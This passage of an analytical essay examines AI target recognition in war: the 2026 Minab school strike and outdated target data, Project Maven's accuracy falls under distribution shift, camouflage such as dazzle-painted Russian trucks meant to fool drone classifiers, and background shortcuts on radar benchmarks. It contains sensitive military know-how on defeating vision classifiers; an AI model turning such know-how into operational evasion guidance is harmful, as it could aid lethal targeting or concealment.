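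Maven had no part in that strike, according to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Katrina Manson's book on the project. One member of the Maven team later claimed that the ten people it killed would have lived if the Pentagon had put AI on its drone feeds sooner. They might have lived if the software had spotted the children in time, but a more reliable label for the car would have made no difference.

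### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, a Tomahawk missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Iranian state media reported 168 dead, most of them children, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. Lotz (2026), in *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes*, puts the number of children killed above 120, and there is still no agreed final count.

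In March, The Irish Times' *US at fault in strike on school in Iran, preliminary inquiry says* (2026) reported that the US military's own preliminary investigation had found the United States responsible. According to its findings, US forces were attacking an adjacent Iranian base that had once included the school building, and officers at US Central Command had created the target coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data.

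The missile apparently went where those officers had sent it. In September a UN fact-finding mission concluded that the school was the intended point of impact, so the deaths were not caused by a stray missile or by damage from an attack on the base next door. Gulf News reported that the mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks. The White House and the State Department rejected the report. The Pentagon has not published its own findings, and Crust News, citing Bloomberg, reported in October that it would not do so until after 3 November at the earliest (*Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms*, 2026).

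The building's change of use was visible. Just Security reports that between 2013 and 2016 a fence went up between the school and the base, the watchtowers came down, and three public entrances opened. Someone painted a sports field on the asphalt and decorated the walls in blue and pink. By February 2026, the signs of a school were visible in open-source satellite imagery. The Defense Intelligence Agency's target coding still listed the building as part of the military installation, and Central Command reportedly did not check that entry against current images.

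Two later accounts explain why the old entry remained. According to a Los Angeles Times investigation that The Decoder summarised, an analyst noticed the change and flagged it in 2019, but the note went unseen because the systems involved were not connected. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays a CNN report in which three sources said that officials had ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, for the sake of "expediency". Both failures may have happened, with officials ignoring general warnings while the specific information about this building never reached the planners.

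On this evidence, the failure came from outdated target data and the lack of a check. None of these accounts describes software misidentifying the school in an image. A classifier that labelled it "building" would have been correct. The error was in its status, which planners took from a database. Maven's map handles status similarly. In Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran*, Manson compares it to Google Earth with white dots, each showing what is there and whether it is friendly or hostile. Unless each dot also includes a date, a user can't tell when someone last checked that information.

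The doubt rule explicitly names schools, but it offers little protection when the planner's record lists the building as military and gives him no cause for doubt. The duty in Article 57 to do everything feasible to verify a target matters more. Human Rights Watch argued in *Iran* (2026) that using outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions.

The Minab strike is a problem for defenders of ATR, because getting the target data right was part of people's job. It also only partly supports Jatho and Kroll. A human analyst discerned that the building had become a school, as their first premise would suggest, but his discovery had no effect on the strike seven years later.

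How much AI contributed is less clear. More than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether AI, including Maven, had been used to identify the school as a target, in a letter of 12 March quoted by Air Force Times. That month, sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed humans rather than AI, but they spoke long before the investigation was complete. The Decoder cites earlier reports that Maven, with Anthropic's Claude model built into it, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the war, though that figure alone doesn't show whether the school was among them.

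AI could have contributed without misidentifying anything. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that AI carried the faulty intelligence into operational decisions at great speed and left fewer opportunities to verify it, but did not necessarily create it. The time needed for checking makes this plausible. If an analyst needs half an hour to compare one target's file with recent imagery, 1,000 targets take 500 hours of work. A force that wants to strike them all on the first day must either find enough analysts or skip the comparison.

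Image recognition might even have helped. Analysts or software can compare old and new satellite pictures of the same site to find changes such as a new wall, new entrances and a painted sports field. Military experts told Semafor it was unclear whether anyone had asked for such a review.

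## Distribution shift and failures in the field

The database entry for the Minab school became wrong because nobody updated it when the building changed. A classifier can go out of date in a similar way. Its parameters reflect images collected at particular places and times, and they stay the same when the war moves to another country or the enemy repaints his lorries. Jatho and Kroll argue in their fourth premise that in a situation that has never come up before, the system still produces an answer, but the answer has no basis. Checking that claim against experience in the field requires a more exact definition of "never come up before".

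### What makes a scenario novel

Every scenario is new in a literal sense, since no drone films the same tank twice from the same spot in the same light. A classifier has to work on some new images to be useful. The question is whether those images are statistically similar to the ones it was trained on.

Let x be an image and y the class of the object in it. The training distribution, p_train(x, y), describes how often each combination of image and class occurs in the process that supplied the training data, and p_use(x, y) describes how often each occurs where the system operates. A scenario is novel for that system if p_use(x, y) ≠ p_train(x, y). Even a condition as familiar to people as snow is novel to a system whose developers collected all their images in a desert.

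The training and field distributions always differ a little, so engineers ask which part has changed. The joint probability of an image x and its class y can be factored in two ways, p(x, y) = p(x) p(y∣x) = p(y) p(x∣y), where p(y∣x) is the probability of the class given the image and p(x∣y) is the probability of the image given the class.

| Shift | Formula | Targeting example |
| --- | --- | --- |
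| Covariate shift | p(x) changes, p(y∣x) stays the same | A detector trained on summer images has to find tanks in snow |
| Label shift | p(y) changes, p(x∣y) stays the same | Half the vehicles in the training set are tanks, but only 2% of those on a supply road are |
| Concept shift | p(y∣x) changes, p(x) stays the same | An army puts captured tanks into service, so an image that used to mean "enemy tank" may now show one of its own |
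| Unseen class | p_train(y) = 0 but p_use(y) > 0 for some y | The enemy fields a vehicle that is not on the class list |

The first three formulas follow *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025), which treats a new class as a kind of label shift. A new class has its own row here because it leaves an ATR system with no correct label to assign, whereas the correct label is still available when tanks become rarer.

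Covariate shift would not harm a classifier that had learned the correct p(y∣x) for every possible image, because a tank in snow is still a tank. Real networks only approximate p(y∣x). The approximation is usually good where they had many training examples, but the training data do little to constrain it elsewhere.

Label shift can make a system's reports much less reliable even if it recognises each kind of vehicle as well as before. Suppose a classifier labels 90% of tanks correctly and mistakes 5% of other vehicles for tanks. On a test set in which half the vehicles are tanks, about 95% of its "tank" labels are right. On a supply road where 20 of 1,000 vehicles are tanks, it labels 18 of the tanks correctly and mistakes 49 of the other 980 vehicles for tanks. Only 18 of its 67 "tank" labels, or 27%, are right.

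Concept shift is routine for any label that describes status, because an object's status can change while its appearance stays the same. A classifier trained on the label "may be attacked" could not distinguish a canvas-covered lorry carrying shells on Monday from the same lorry carrying refugees on Tuesday, however many pictures of lorries it had learned from.

Engineers call an image out of distribution if its probability under the training distribution, p_train(x), falls below some very small threshold that they choose. Crossing that threshold doesn't determine whether the network will be wrong, since it may classify a strange image correctly or a familiar one incorrectly. Hodge and colleagues also separate the training distribution from the "operational design domain", the conditions for which the developers make their safety claims. For a car built for Europe, a Chinese traffic sign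 lies outside that domain. A rare European sign lies inside it, but the car may never have learned the sign from the few examples in its training data. An ATR system sold for use in all seasons but trained mostly on summer images would have the second problem, because winter would be inside its operational design domain but rare in its training data.

### The ATR community's own terms

ATR engineers have long tested for shift under other names. Under **standard operating conditions**, the test images closely resemble the training images. In the usual MSTAR test, the radar looked down at the vehicles at an angle of 17 degrees for the training images and 15 degrees for the test images. Under **extended operating conditions**, testers deliberately change something:

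- the viewing angle, for example to 30 degrees;
- the variant, such as a T-72 with extra fuel drums or added armour;
- the articulation, meaning the position of moving parts such as a turret or a hatch;
- the concealment, such as netting, or trees that hide part of the vehicle.

Most of these are covariate shifts, since the vehicle's class stays the same while its image changes. A new variant can be either a covariate shift or an unseen class, depending on the classifier's list of classes. A T-72 with added armour is an unusual example of a familiar class if the only label for it is "tank". If the list names individual versions and omits this one, none of the available labels is correct.

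Extended conditions are a much better test than standard ones. But as with confusers, testers can include only the conditions they have thought of, and they often vary one at a time. In the field, a tank may be a new variant, under a net, in snow, with its turret turned, and seen from an angle nobody tested, all at once.

### Maven in the jungle and the snow

The best-known field evidence comes from Project Maven, and most of it reached the public through one reporter, Katrina Manson of Bloomberg. In her book *Project Maven* (2026), she reports that models with a 70% success rate in Afghanistan fell to 30% in the Philippines, where people walked in front of thick green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. She told The Wire China that accuracy there fell to 30% "or lower", and that the objects were different as well as the background. Since at least these two things changed, we can't tell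 from the figures how much of the fall was due to each. Networks do sometimes use the background as a cue, but controlled experiments are a better way to measure how much they rely on it.

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the algorithms failed again. According to Manson, they couldn't recognise objects in snow, recognise tanks, or tell an intact tank from one whose turret had been blown off. Detection scores dropped to between 10% and 30%. Snow is a covariate shift. Tanks may have been close to an unseen class for models whose data came largely from wars against insurgents. The turretless tank is harder to categorise. To a programmer it may be a tank in an odd configuration, but an officer assessing battle damage needs a separate class for wrecks, because labelling one a "tank" could lead to a second missile strike on it.

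These failures only partly match Jatho and Kroll's premise. Maven's early algorithms did give baseless answers. According to Manson's book, they labelled clouds as flying school buses in Somalia in 2017, and trees as people and rocks as buildings in Afghanistan a year later. But her examples from the Philippines and Ukraine are mostly of objects the software failed to detect. When the software misses a tank, the operator has no answer to doubt, because the map looks the same as it would if the road were empty.

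In 2024, Bloomberg published a comparison of Project Maven with people. The Kyiv Independent's *NYT: Project Maven AI having mixed results on Ukraine's battlefields* relays that soldiers correctly identified a tank 84% of the time and Maven about 60%, and that Maven's score fell to 30% in snow. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting* gives the same 60% and 84% as success rates for identifying objects in general, and attributes the human score to analysts who worked with the Army's 18th Airborne Corps. Neither account gives a separate score for people in snow, so comparing 84% with 30% could mean comparing people in good weather with a machine in bad weather. Maven's fall from about 60% to 30% is more informative because it compares the system with itself.

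All these numbers are weak measurements, because none comes with a published test that states how many images it used, whether "success" meant finding an object or naming it, or how many false alarms the system raised at that setting. Manson reports separately that Maven still made ten incorrect detections per square kilometre long after it arrived in Ukraine. She also told The Wire China that the team struggled to test its algorithms, partly because it had no human baseline to compare them with, so the 84% presumably comes from a later or separate exercise.

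An accuracy percentage can mean little on its own. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*, citing Defense One, put the first algorithm's accuracy at about 80% for people, vehicles and types of building, a week into its first trials in the Middle East. Yet Manson told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that analysts who received early algorithms in Somalia soon stopped using them. The software assessed each video frame separately, so its markings flickered on and off and distracted viewers. At 30 frames a second, a detector that finds an object in 80% of frames will miss it in six frames every second, on average.

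The evidence that accuracy fell is much stronger than the evidence for how far it fell. Accuracy dropped in more than one theatre, for different reasons, and in Ukraine it rose again after contractors retrained the models on local images. That recovery is the strongest evidence, because retraining would not have helped much if the cause had been a poor camera. The falls are also consistent with a US Air Force test in which a system with a claimed success rate of 90% achieved about 25%.

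Less dramatic changes can also do harm. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), written to advise the US Air Force, warns that dirt on a sensor, a slowly changing landscape or an update to the sensor's software can shift the data. It gives weather below freezing as an example of a gap in training data. These conditions are all familiar, as are winter in Ukraine and greenery in the Philippines. The phrase "never come up before" therefore makes the critics' premise sound narrower than it needs to be, because ordinary conditions can defeat a classifier. It also makes the problem sound less preventable than it is, since someone could have collected pictures of snow beforehand.

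### Striped trucks and a cardboard box

An enemy can also create a shift on purpose. In late May 2026, photographs of strangely painted Russian army trucks began to appear on social media. *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* (Newdick, 2026) described two patterns on Ural and KAMAZ trucks, zebra-like stripes and swirling leaf shapes, both running over the wheels and tyres. Ukraine was then expanding its drone attacks on Russian supply routes, partly with the American-made Hornet, whose software can pick out possible targets for an operator to confirm. The paint makes a truck easier for a person to see, so it makes sense only as a defence against software.

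Euromaidan Press' *Russia paints military trucks with zebra stripes to confuse Ukrainian drone AI* (2026) summarises an interview in which Geert De Cubber, who works on autonomous systems at Belgium's Royal Military Academy, explained the idea. A network learns to associate a class with shape, texture, markings and colour. Because Russian vehicles often share the same camouflage, the network learns to associate that paint with them. High-contrast stripes remove the familiar colours and add strong edges where no truck in the training data has them. Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas said in UT Austin Radionavigation Lab's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026) that the paint "pushes the vehicles 'out of distribution'". In the table's terms, this is a covariate shift, because the stripes change the truck's appearance but not its correct label.

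Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how well the paint works. It leaves the cab, wheels and outline visible, so a network that relies mainly on shape might still detect the truck. One of the Russian military bloggers quoted in France 24's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026) thought it unlikely that the paint would affect modern algorithms. Branka Marijan, a researcher at Project Ploughshares in Canada, pointed out that thermal cameras detect the heat of an engine, which a pattern of paint doesn't hide. A simple test would be to film painted and unpainted trucks of the same model from the same heights and count how often the software finds each. Either army may have done this in private. A spokesperson for Brave1, Ukraine's state-backed defence technology platform, said only that Russia keeps testing new camouflage and that Ukrainian developers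 adapt.

Experts expect any benefit to be brief. Humphreys said that developers would have to retrain the classifier on thousands of images of painted vehicles, after which the Russians could change the pattern again. Newdick noted that the stripes might even become a liability, because nothing else on the battlefield looks like them and developers could train drones to look for them. Marijan warned that if developers train a system too heavily on one pattern, it may also flag a logo on a civilian vehicle or something printed on a building.

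Before the trucks, Russian bombers appeared in 2023 with car tyres laid across their wings. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said a year later that many computer vision models have difficulty identifying an aircraft with tyres on its wings, but she gave no figures either.

Paul Scharre's *Four Battlegrounds* (2023) recounts a story from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. For several days, engineers refined a robot's ability to detect people while a group of Marines walked around it. They then parked the robot in the middle of a traffic circle and challenged the Marines to reach it undetected. All eight succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box and could be heard giggling, and another stripped a fir tree and walked along disguised as one.

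This was a single informal trial of an early system, known from one official's recollection, and it is not evidence about detectors in 2026. It does illustrate how easily people can create a distribution shift. The engineers had data on people, including these same people, but the data showed them walking. A somersault is an extreme articulation and a box is a form of concealment, both categories that ATR testers already knew, but the engineers had failed to foresee these particular examples.

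Academic researchers have spent more effort on a sophisticated version of the problem, in which an attacker calculates a pattern to fool a particular network. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a study for the research institute RAND, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues examined whether an enemy could use such patterns to hide valuable equipment from US military AI. They concluded that these attacks pose less risk than the academic literature implies, because the attacker must know a great deal about the system, and an effect that works on a computer is hard to reproduce on a real object in front of a real sensor. Combining different kinds of sensor lowers the risk further. The study did not examine decoys.

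The RAND result is reassuring about calculated patterns but much less so about distribution shift in general. One reason for the result is that an enemy often has cheaper and more effective ways to hide, such as a cardboard box, that don't require studying the network.

### Testing the reply that retraining closes the gap

Defenders of ATR can point out that every failure described so far has an obvious remedy. A system that misses tanks in snow can be retrained with images of tanks in snow. Ukraine is their best example. Manson told The Wire China that the Americans brought over satellites, collected images of the Russian tanks lined up on the route to Kyiv, and had the vendors retrain their algorithms. Scores that had dropped to between 10% and 30% began to recover.

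Her accounts differ on how fast the recovery was. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), she spoke of retraining the algorithms overnight, but she told The Wire China that the recovery "took time". Both can be true, because running the training program is probably the quick part. According to her book, one algorithm might need 10,000 accurately labelled images. At 30 seconds per image, labelling them would take one person about 83 hours. Maven's first labellers, volunteers from the armed services, were inconsistent, and some were so fed up that they scrawled expletives on the imagery. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which oversees part of the project, now has a $700 million contract for labelling alone.

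The images also have to exist. A long column of tanks on a road is a very convenient source of them, but a dozen vehicles of a new type, kept under trees, would supply far fewer.

Somebody has to notice the failure before any of this can begin. Zhang and colleagues estimated how long each step would take after a deliberate attack on an AI system. They allowed days to weeks to develop a countermeasure, hours to distribute new software, and weeks to train personnel. They gave no figure for detecting the attack and called the time highly variable, since it depends on luck, how often people make spot checks, and statistical alerts. Their estimate should also apply to accidental shifts. Missed targets are the worst case, because an analyst can report a false alarm but has nothing to report when a truck drives past undetected. The outside world learned about the striped trucks from photographs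 on social media, including posts by pro-Russian bloggers. The National Academies committee wrote that AI models "do not know what they do not know", so people can't rely on the software to report its own failures.

How long a repair lasts depends on what caused the shift. A good set of winter images should remain useful next winter, because snow does not change in response to retraining. But an enemy who uses paint to fool the system can respond by changing the pattern. If the Russians changed their pattern every 30 days, and the Ukrainians needed ten days to notice it, collect images and retrain, an effective pattern would protect the trucks for a third of the time. Halving the delay would reduce that to a sixth, but only a system that could handle a new pattern without retraining would reduce it to zero.

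There is also little evidence that fixing one failure prevented the next. According to Manson, algorithms trained for the desert and algorithms trained for the Philippines both failed quickly in Ukraine. She also writes in her book that in 2021 and 2022 the team cut more than 1,500 algorithms to about two dozen for use there. These were mostly older-generation models, and newer ones that are first trained on much broader data may work better in new conditions.

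In 2023 the United States began a large effort to gather imagery of Chinese ships in advance, and Maven's developers later showed the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff an algorithm that could recognise a Chinese destroyer. Manson told The Wire China that accuracy was still "not where anyone would want it to be", despite the enormous amount of data. On a drone boat with one camera, a splash of sea water on the lens could stop the system from tracking a ship. She told Bateman that target recognition had not succeeded on the autonomous drones meant for the Pacific, though she also blamed late deliveries, bureaucratic infighting and the difficulty of fitting the software to many different drones.

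Collecting data in advance works only for what can be seen of an enemy's equipment in peacetime. Destroyers are hard to hide, but an army can wait until the first day of a war to use a new paint scheme. Manson thinks a mismatch between algorithms and the terrain or the enemy's weapons would matter most in those opening days.

Manson's *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare* describes how Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran Maven, pushed the military to use minimally tested systems in real wars because he thought AI could improve only on the battlefield, before it was ready or reliable. He accepted that a system would often perform badly when first used in a new place, and treated that first use as a source of training data. Poor performance is easier to accept when analysts are watching the same video and can spot what the software missed. If a drone has lost its link and is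 searching alone, nobody sees what it misses, and its footage may never come back to be labelled.

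## Shortcut learning and how much of the score comes from the vehicle

In a well-known story about neural networks, the US Army wants software that can spot tanks hidden among trees. Researchers photograph the same wood with and without tanks, then train a network to tell the two sets apart. It succeeds, even on photographs left out of training, but fails completely on pictures they take later. Someone then notices that the photographs with tanks were taken on a sunny day and the others on a cloudy one, so the network had learned to recognise the weather instead of the tanks.

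This probably never happened. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects versions of the story from several decades, and none of them leads back to a first-hand report. The details also contradict each other. The tanks may be American, Soviet or made of plywood, and in some versions the sunny photos show the empty forest instead of the tanks. In Marvin Minsky's version, the difference came from how two rolls of film were developed, not from the weather. Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus already called the story a "legend" when they published a version in 1992. *Detecting Tanks*, a separate search for the origin, ruled out one promising set of tank images because it was newer than the 1992 version.

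The story may have grown out of a question at a conference. The computer scientist Edward Fredkin recalled in 2013 that about 50 years earlier he had heard a talk in Los Angeles on a network that detected tanks, and had suggested that it had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. Nobody seems to have confirmed this. The talk may have been about a system that Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall built in the early 1960s to find tanks in aerial photographs. If so, Fredkin was probably wrong, because their processing reduced the photographs to edges, which discards overall brightness. The Army liked the results enough to classify the final reports.

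*The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* argues that people should replace the story with real examples because it exaggerates a real problem. Radar target recognition has a well-documented example, although it concerns a benchmark rather than a system in service.

### Why training rewards the wrong cue

A shortcut is a cue that separates the classes in the training data but is not part of the object, like the sunshine in the story. Networks learn shortcuts because training adjusts the parameters to lower the average loss, regardless of which pixels belong to the vehicle. The loss for each image is usually −log p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct label, so a cue in the grass can lower it as effectively as a cue in the turret.

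Suppose a test team parks a tank in long, wet grass and a lorry in short, dry grass, and images both from every side. A rule based on the vehicle's shape gets only 95% of the training images right, because some views are ambiguous, while a rule based on the grass gets 99%. Training will favour the grass rule, or some mixture of the two. Holding back a third of the images for testing won't reveal the problem, because they show the same grass. But if the team swaps the two vehicles, the grass rule will get nearly every image wrong.

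A more direct check is to hide the vehicle and test whether the network can still identify it. If it can, the network is using something else in the image. Hiding everything except the vehicle then shows whether the vehicle alone is enough to identify it.

### Two decades of warnings about MSTAR

Researchers have long known about the problem in MSTAR. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, credits Schumacher and Rosenbach (2004) and Schumacher and Schiller (2005) with showing that several ATR methods scored well because a vehicle's training and test images shared a background. They warned against assuming that MSTAR results would hold in real conditions.

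Belloni, Aouf and colleagues, in *Explainability of Deep SAR ATR Through Feature Analysis*, trained a network on complete MSTAR images and then blacked out parts of the test images. The network named 98% of the vehicles correctly when the whole image was visible, 27% when the vehicle was hidden, and 33% when only the vehicle and its radar shadow were visible.

These averages combine very different results for different vehicles. The network named 99% of the ZSU anti-aircraft vehicles from the vehicle alone. For the BTR-70 armoured carrier, it managed 6% from the vehicle alone and 70% from the background alone. It named 97% of the ZIL lorries from the background, but Belloni and colleagues suspected that "ZIL" might be its answer when it was unsure. A network that has seen only complete images may also fail on a partly blacked-out one because the black patch is unfamiliar, so the drops in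 accuracy may exaggerate how much each region matters.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, wanted a single figure for each region's contribution. They used the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings fairly among its players. Here the players are the vehicle (T), its shadow (S) and the background (C, for clutter). The winnings, v, are the network's score for the correct class when only the listed regions are visible. The background's credit is the amount it adds, averaged over every order in which the three regions could appear:

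φ(C) = ⅓[v(C) − v(∅)] + ⅙[v(C,T) − v(T)] + ⅙[v(C,S) − v(S)] + ⅓[v(C,T,S) − v(T,S)]

where v(∅) is the score when no region is visible. Across eight networks, the background's share of the credit ranged from 27% to 50%. The network with the highest test accuracy, ConvNeXt-Tiny, was also the one with the largest background share. It gave the vehicle only 27%. Someone choosing a network by its MSTAR score would have picked the one that used the grass most.

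Li and colleagues also found how the grass around a vehicle can reveal the vehicle's class. The ratio of the vehicle's average brightness to the background's differed between classes, in the same way in the training and test images. When they rescaled the background to remove this difference, its share of the contribution to the classification fell, but the larger networks still used its texture. The fields were all flat grassland, but plants reflect radar differently depending on their height, density and wetness.

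Panati, Wagner and Brüggenwirth (2022) disagree. In *Feature Relevance Evaluation using Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP*, they made heatmaps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influenced the answer, and concluded that their MSTAR network used only the vehicle and that the background played "no role". That may be true of their network, but networks clearly differ. In a 2018 study that Shaya describes, Heiligers and Huizing applied one of the same methods to another MSTAR network and found that it relied on the background for six of the ten vehicles.

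### Hiding the vehicle on a newer benchmark

*ATRNet-STAR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents a larger and more realistic dataset intended to replace MSTAR. A drone-mounted radar imaged 40 types of civilian vehicle in a city, at a factory, in woodland, on sandstone and on bare soil. One official test divides the images at random, 70% for training and 30% for testing. In another, networks train on the two open settings, sandstone and bare soil, and are tested on the three cluttered ones. A ConvNeXt network scored 96.0% on the random split and 16.5% on the new scenes, where the best of the ten methods reached 33.6%. Liu and colleagues suspected that the background was interfering.

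Shaya tested this suspicion by training separate networks, mostly ConvNeXt-Small, on different versions of the same images. In one version, a black square covers the vehicle, and in another, everything outside the square is black. The square is the same size in every image of a test, so it can't reveal how big the vehicle is. Another version contains only the position of the square, with no image, to check whether the vehicle's place in the picture reveals what it is. Shaya trained each network three times from different random starting points and averaged the results.

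| Test | Guessing | Whole image | Background only | Vehicle only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MSTAR, standard conditions | 10% | 99.1% | 73.3% | 98.5% |
| ATRNet-STAR, same scenes | 2.5% | 90.8% | 63.3% | 87.3% |
| ATRNet-STAR, new scenes | 2.5% | 22.8% | 6.9% | 30.8% |

On MSTAR, the square covers the central 96 × 96 pixels of a 128 × 128 image, leaving only a frame of ground 16 pixels wide. The network classifies almost three-quarters of the vehicles correctly from this frame. A small network that was not pretrained on other images still got 61.8% from the same frame, so the effect does not depend on one large modern network.

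These networks were trained on masked images, so the black square was not new to them, whereas it may have been new to the network that Belloni and colleagues tested. The 73.3% therefore measures how much the background reveals about the class, not how much a network relies on the background when given the whole image.

ATRNet-STAR has the same problem despite its five settings, probably because the vehicles were seldom moved. Liu and colleagues write that time and cost kept them from changing the positions often. If a van stands beside the same wall in dozens of images, a model can use the wall to identify the van, and a random split puts that wall in both the training and the test set. Shaya notes that images of one vehicle from neighbouring directions are near-duplicates, and avoided making new random splits for that reason, but the official split is also random. The position of the square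 explains very little, since on its own it gave 5.2%.

Including the background lowered accuracy in the new scenes. The network given whole images scored 96.8% on its training scenes but only 22.8% on the new ones. The network given only the vehicle scored 30.8% on the new scenes and did better in all three new settings. The network given only the background fell from 75.6% on the training scenes to 6.9% on the new ones, so what it had learned about the ground was useful only in the training scenes.

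A cue that no longer carries information can still push a network towards the wrong answer. Suppose the vehicle's image favours "tank" over "lorry" by 4 to 1, but the ground around it favoured "lorry" by 9 to 1 in the training data. If the two cues are independent, multiplying the odds gives 9 to 4 for "lorry". In a new place where the ground means nothing, the correct odds are 4 to 1 for "tank", but a network that still applies the old factor will answer "lorry".

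However, the background explains only a small part of the drop. After the change of scene, the whole-image network lost 74 percentage points, and the vehicle-only network still lost 64. Much of that loss probably comes from changes in the vehicle's own image. Buildings and trees hide parts of the vehicle or put it in shadow. Radar also places each reflection according to its distance from the antenna, so the top of a tall tree can appear in the same pixels as a vehicle in front of it, an effect called layover.

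The training data were also narrow, since they showed 29 of the 40 vehicles only on sandstone. Even in the "vehicle only" images, about two-thirds of the visible area is ground, because the square is 80 pixels wide and a typical vehicle's box is 45.

Shaya worked alone, used few architectures and capped the number of training images, which is why the whole-image score of 90.8% on the random split is below the official 96.0%. Blacking out pixels also produces images unlike any real scene, even if the network has trained on such images. These limits mostly affect the exact percentages. The official results, which come from ten methods and involve no masking, show the same sharp drop on new scenes.

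### A radar foundation model that uses the background more

One possible remedy was to start from better features. Shaya's ConvNeXt had first trained on everyday photographs, which look very different from radar images. *SARATR-X* (2024) introduced a foundation model for radar, a network that trains on a large general collection before developers adapt it to particular tasks. The model trained on about 180,000 radar images, and the paper reported high performance and "generalizability" across several sets of targets.

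When Shaya repeated the experiments with SARATR-X, it scored about the same as ConvNeXt on whole images. With the vehicle hidden, it scored higher than ConvNeXt, at 79.2% against 73.3% on MSTAR and 67.5% against 63.3% on ATRNet-STAR. Like ConvNeXt, it did poorly when the scene changed, scoring 16.8% on whole images and 26.1% on the vehicle alone. Including the background therefore lowered its score by about 9 points, compared with 8 for ConvNeXt.

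The probable reason is how SARATR-X was pretrained. Its developers used masked image modelling, which hides patches of an image and trains the network, without labels, to predict them from the rest. In a typical ATRNet-STAR image, the box around the vehicle takes up about 12% of the area, and most of the rest is ground. If the pretraining images were similar, the network could do well mainly by learning to predict soil, grass and gravel. It would then already have detailed features for the ground when training to name vehicles began, and those features would lower the loss in a benchmark where the ground helps predict the vehicle type.

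Shaya offers this explanation but did not test it. SARATR-X also differs from ConvNeXt in architecture, and the images had to be enlarged from 128 to 224 pixels to suit it. A fairer test would pretrain two copies of one architecture, one on photographs and the other on radar images, and then hide the vehicles.

### Able to use the vehicle but not obliged to

Critics of ATR can argue that a network that identifies 73.3% of MSTAR images from the ground alone is not recognising vehicles. Defenders can reply that it identifies 98.5% from the vehicle alone. These figures add up to 171.8%, so for at least seven images in ten, either the ground or the vehicle would have been enough by itself, and the labels don't specify which the network should use.

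The MSTAR square for "vehicle only" is 64 pixels wide and the vehicles measure roughly 40, so it also includes some ground that could contribute to the score. But Heiligers and Huizing cut along the vehicles' outlines and still reported 97.2%. Dong, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Background Debiased SAR Target Recognition via Causal Interventional Regularizer*, found that two networks became more accurate the less background the images contained. Shaya found a slight effect in the opposite direction on MSTAR, but in both studies the vehicle was enough for a high score.

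On MSTAR, a network can learn the vehicle, as the defenders say, but the critics are right that a score of 99% doesn't show that it has. The most direct evidence comes from changing only the ground. Shaya cites work by Geng and colleagues in which accuracy fell to between 50% and 60% when they gave the test vehicles a different background, so the networks must have been relying on the ground for many of their answers.

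Developers can reduce this reliance most simply by cropping or masking the background before classification. In Shaya's test, this brought an ordinary ConvNeXt close to the best official result on new scenes, which came from HDANet, a network that also learns to separate the vehicle from its surroundings. *Feature Disentanglement Based on Dual-Mask-Guided Slot Attention for SAR ATR Across Backgrounds* (2025) describes another design that separates target features from background features, and reports a gain of about 2% over other advanced methods on MSTAR and a set of ship images. But even with the background removed, a vehicle still looks different beside a factory wall, and none of these methods gets a network much above 30% on ATRNet-STAR's new scenes.

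### When context is good evidence

People use context too. A grey shape on the open sea is probably a ship, and nobody thinks a lookout is cheating when he takes the sea into account. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* includes an anecdote about a lecturer from Czechoslovakia, who said that he expected to see tanks on a motorway, whereas most British people didn't. Both expectations were presumably sensible in the countries where people had formed them.

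Context is a reliable cue, rather than a shortcut, if its link to the target will still hold where the system is used. Ships are on water in every ocean, and tracked vehicles leave track marks in any soft ground. A vehicle in MSTAR appears with a certain patch of grass because someone parked it there. Similarly, in a study by Lapuschkin and colleagues that *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* cites, an older type of classifier identified horses by a copyright watermark on the photographs, which is useless anywhere else. Many cases fall between these extremes. A deep network in the same study may have identified aeroplanes partly by the sky behind them, which helps with aeroplanes in flight but not with parked ones, the ones an air force would most like to find.

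Some of what looks like background in a radar image comes from the vehicle. Belloni and colleagues point out that radar waves can bounce between the vehicle and the ground before they return, leaving traces outside the vehicle's outline that carry information about its height and shape. Cutting those traces away would remove real evidence. However, the traces are unlikely to explain much of Shaya's result. The frame of ground in the MSTAR test begins well away from the vehicle. On ATRNet-STAR, the background became almost useless in new scenes, whereas traces of the vehicle should have survived at least in part.

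Even useful context can mislead an operator who doesn't know that the classifier has used it. Suppose the software labels a blurred shape "T-72" largely because it stands on ground where tanks stood in the training images. The operator sees that the place is a likely one for tanks and decides that the label must be right, so he counts the same evidence twice. A human colleague could tell him, "I can't really make it out, but that's where they usually park." A label and a score don't show how much of the identification came from the vehicle and how much from its surroundings.

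### The viewing angle as a cue

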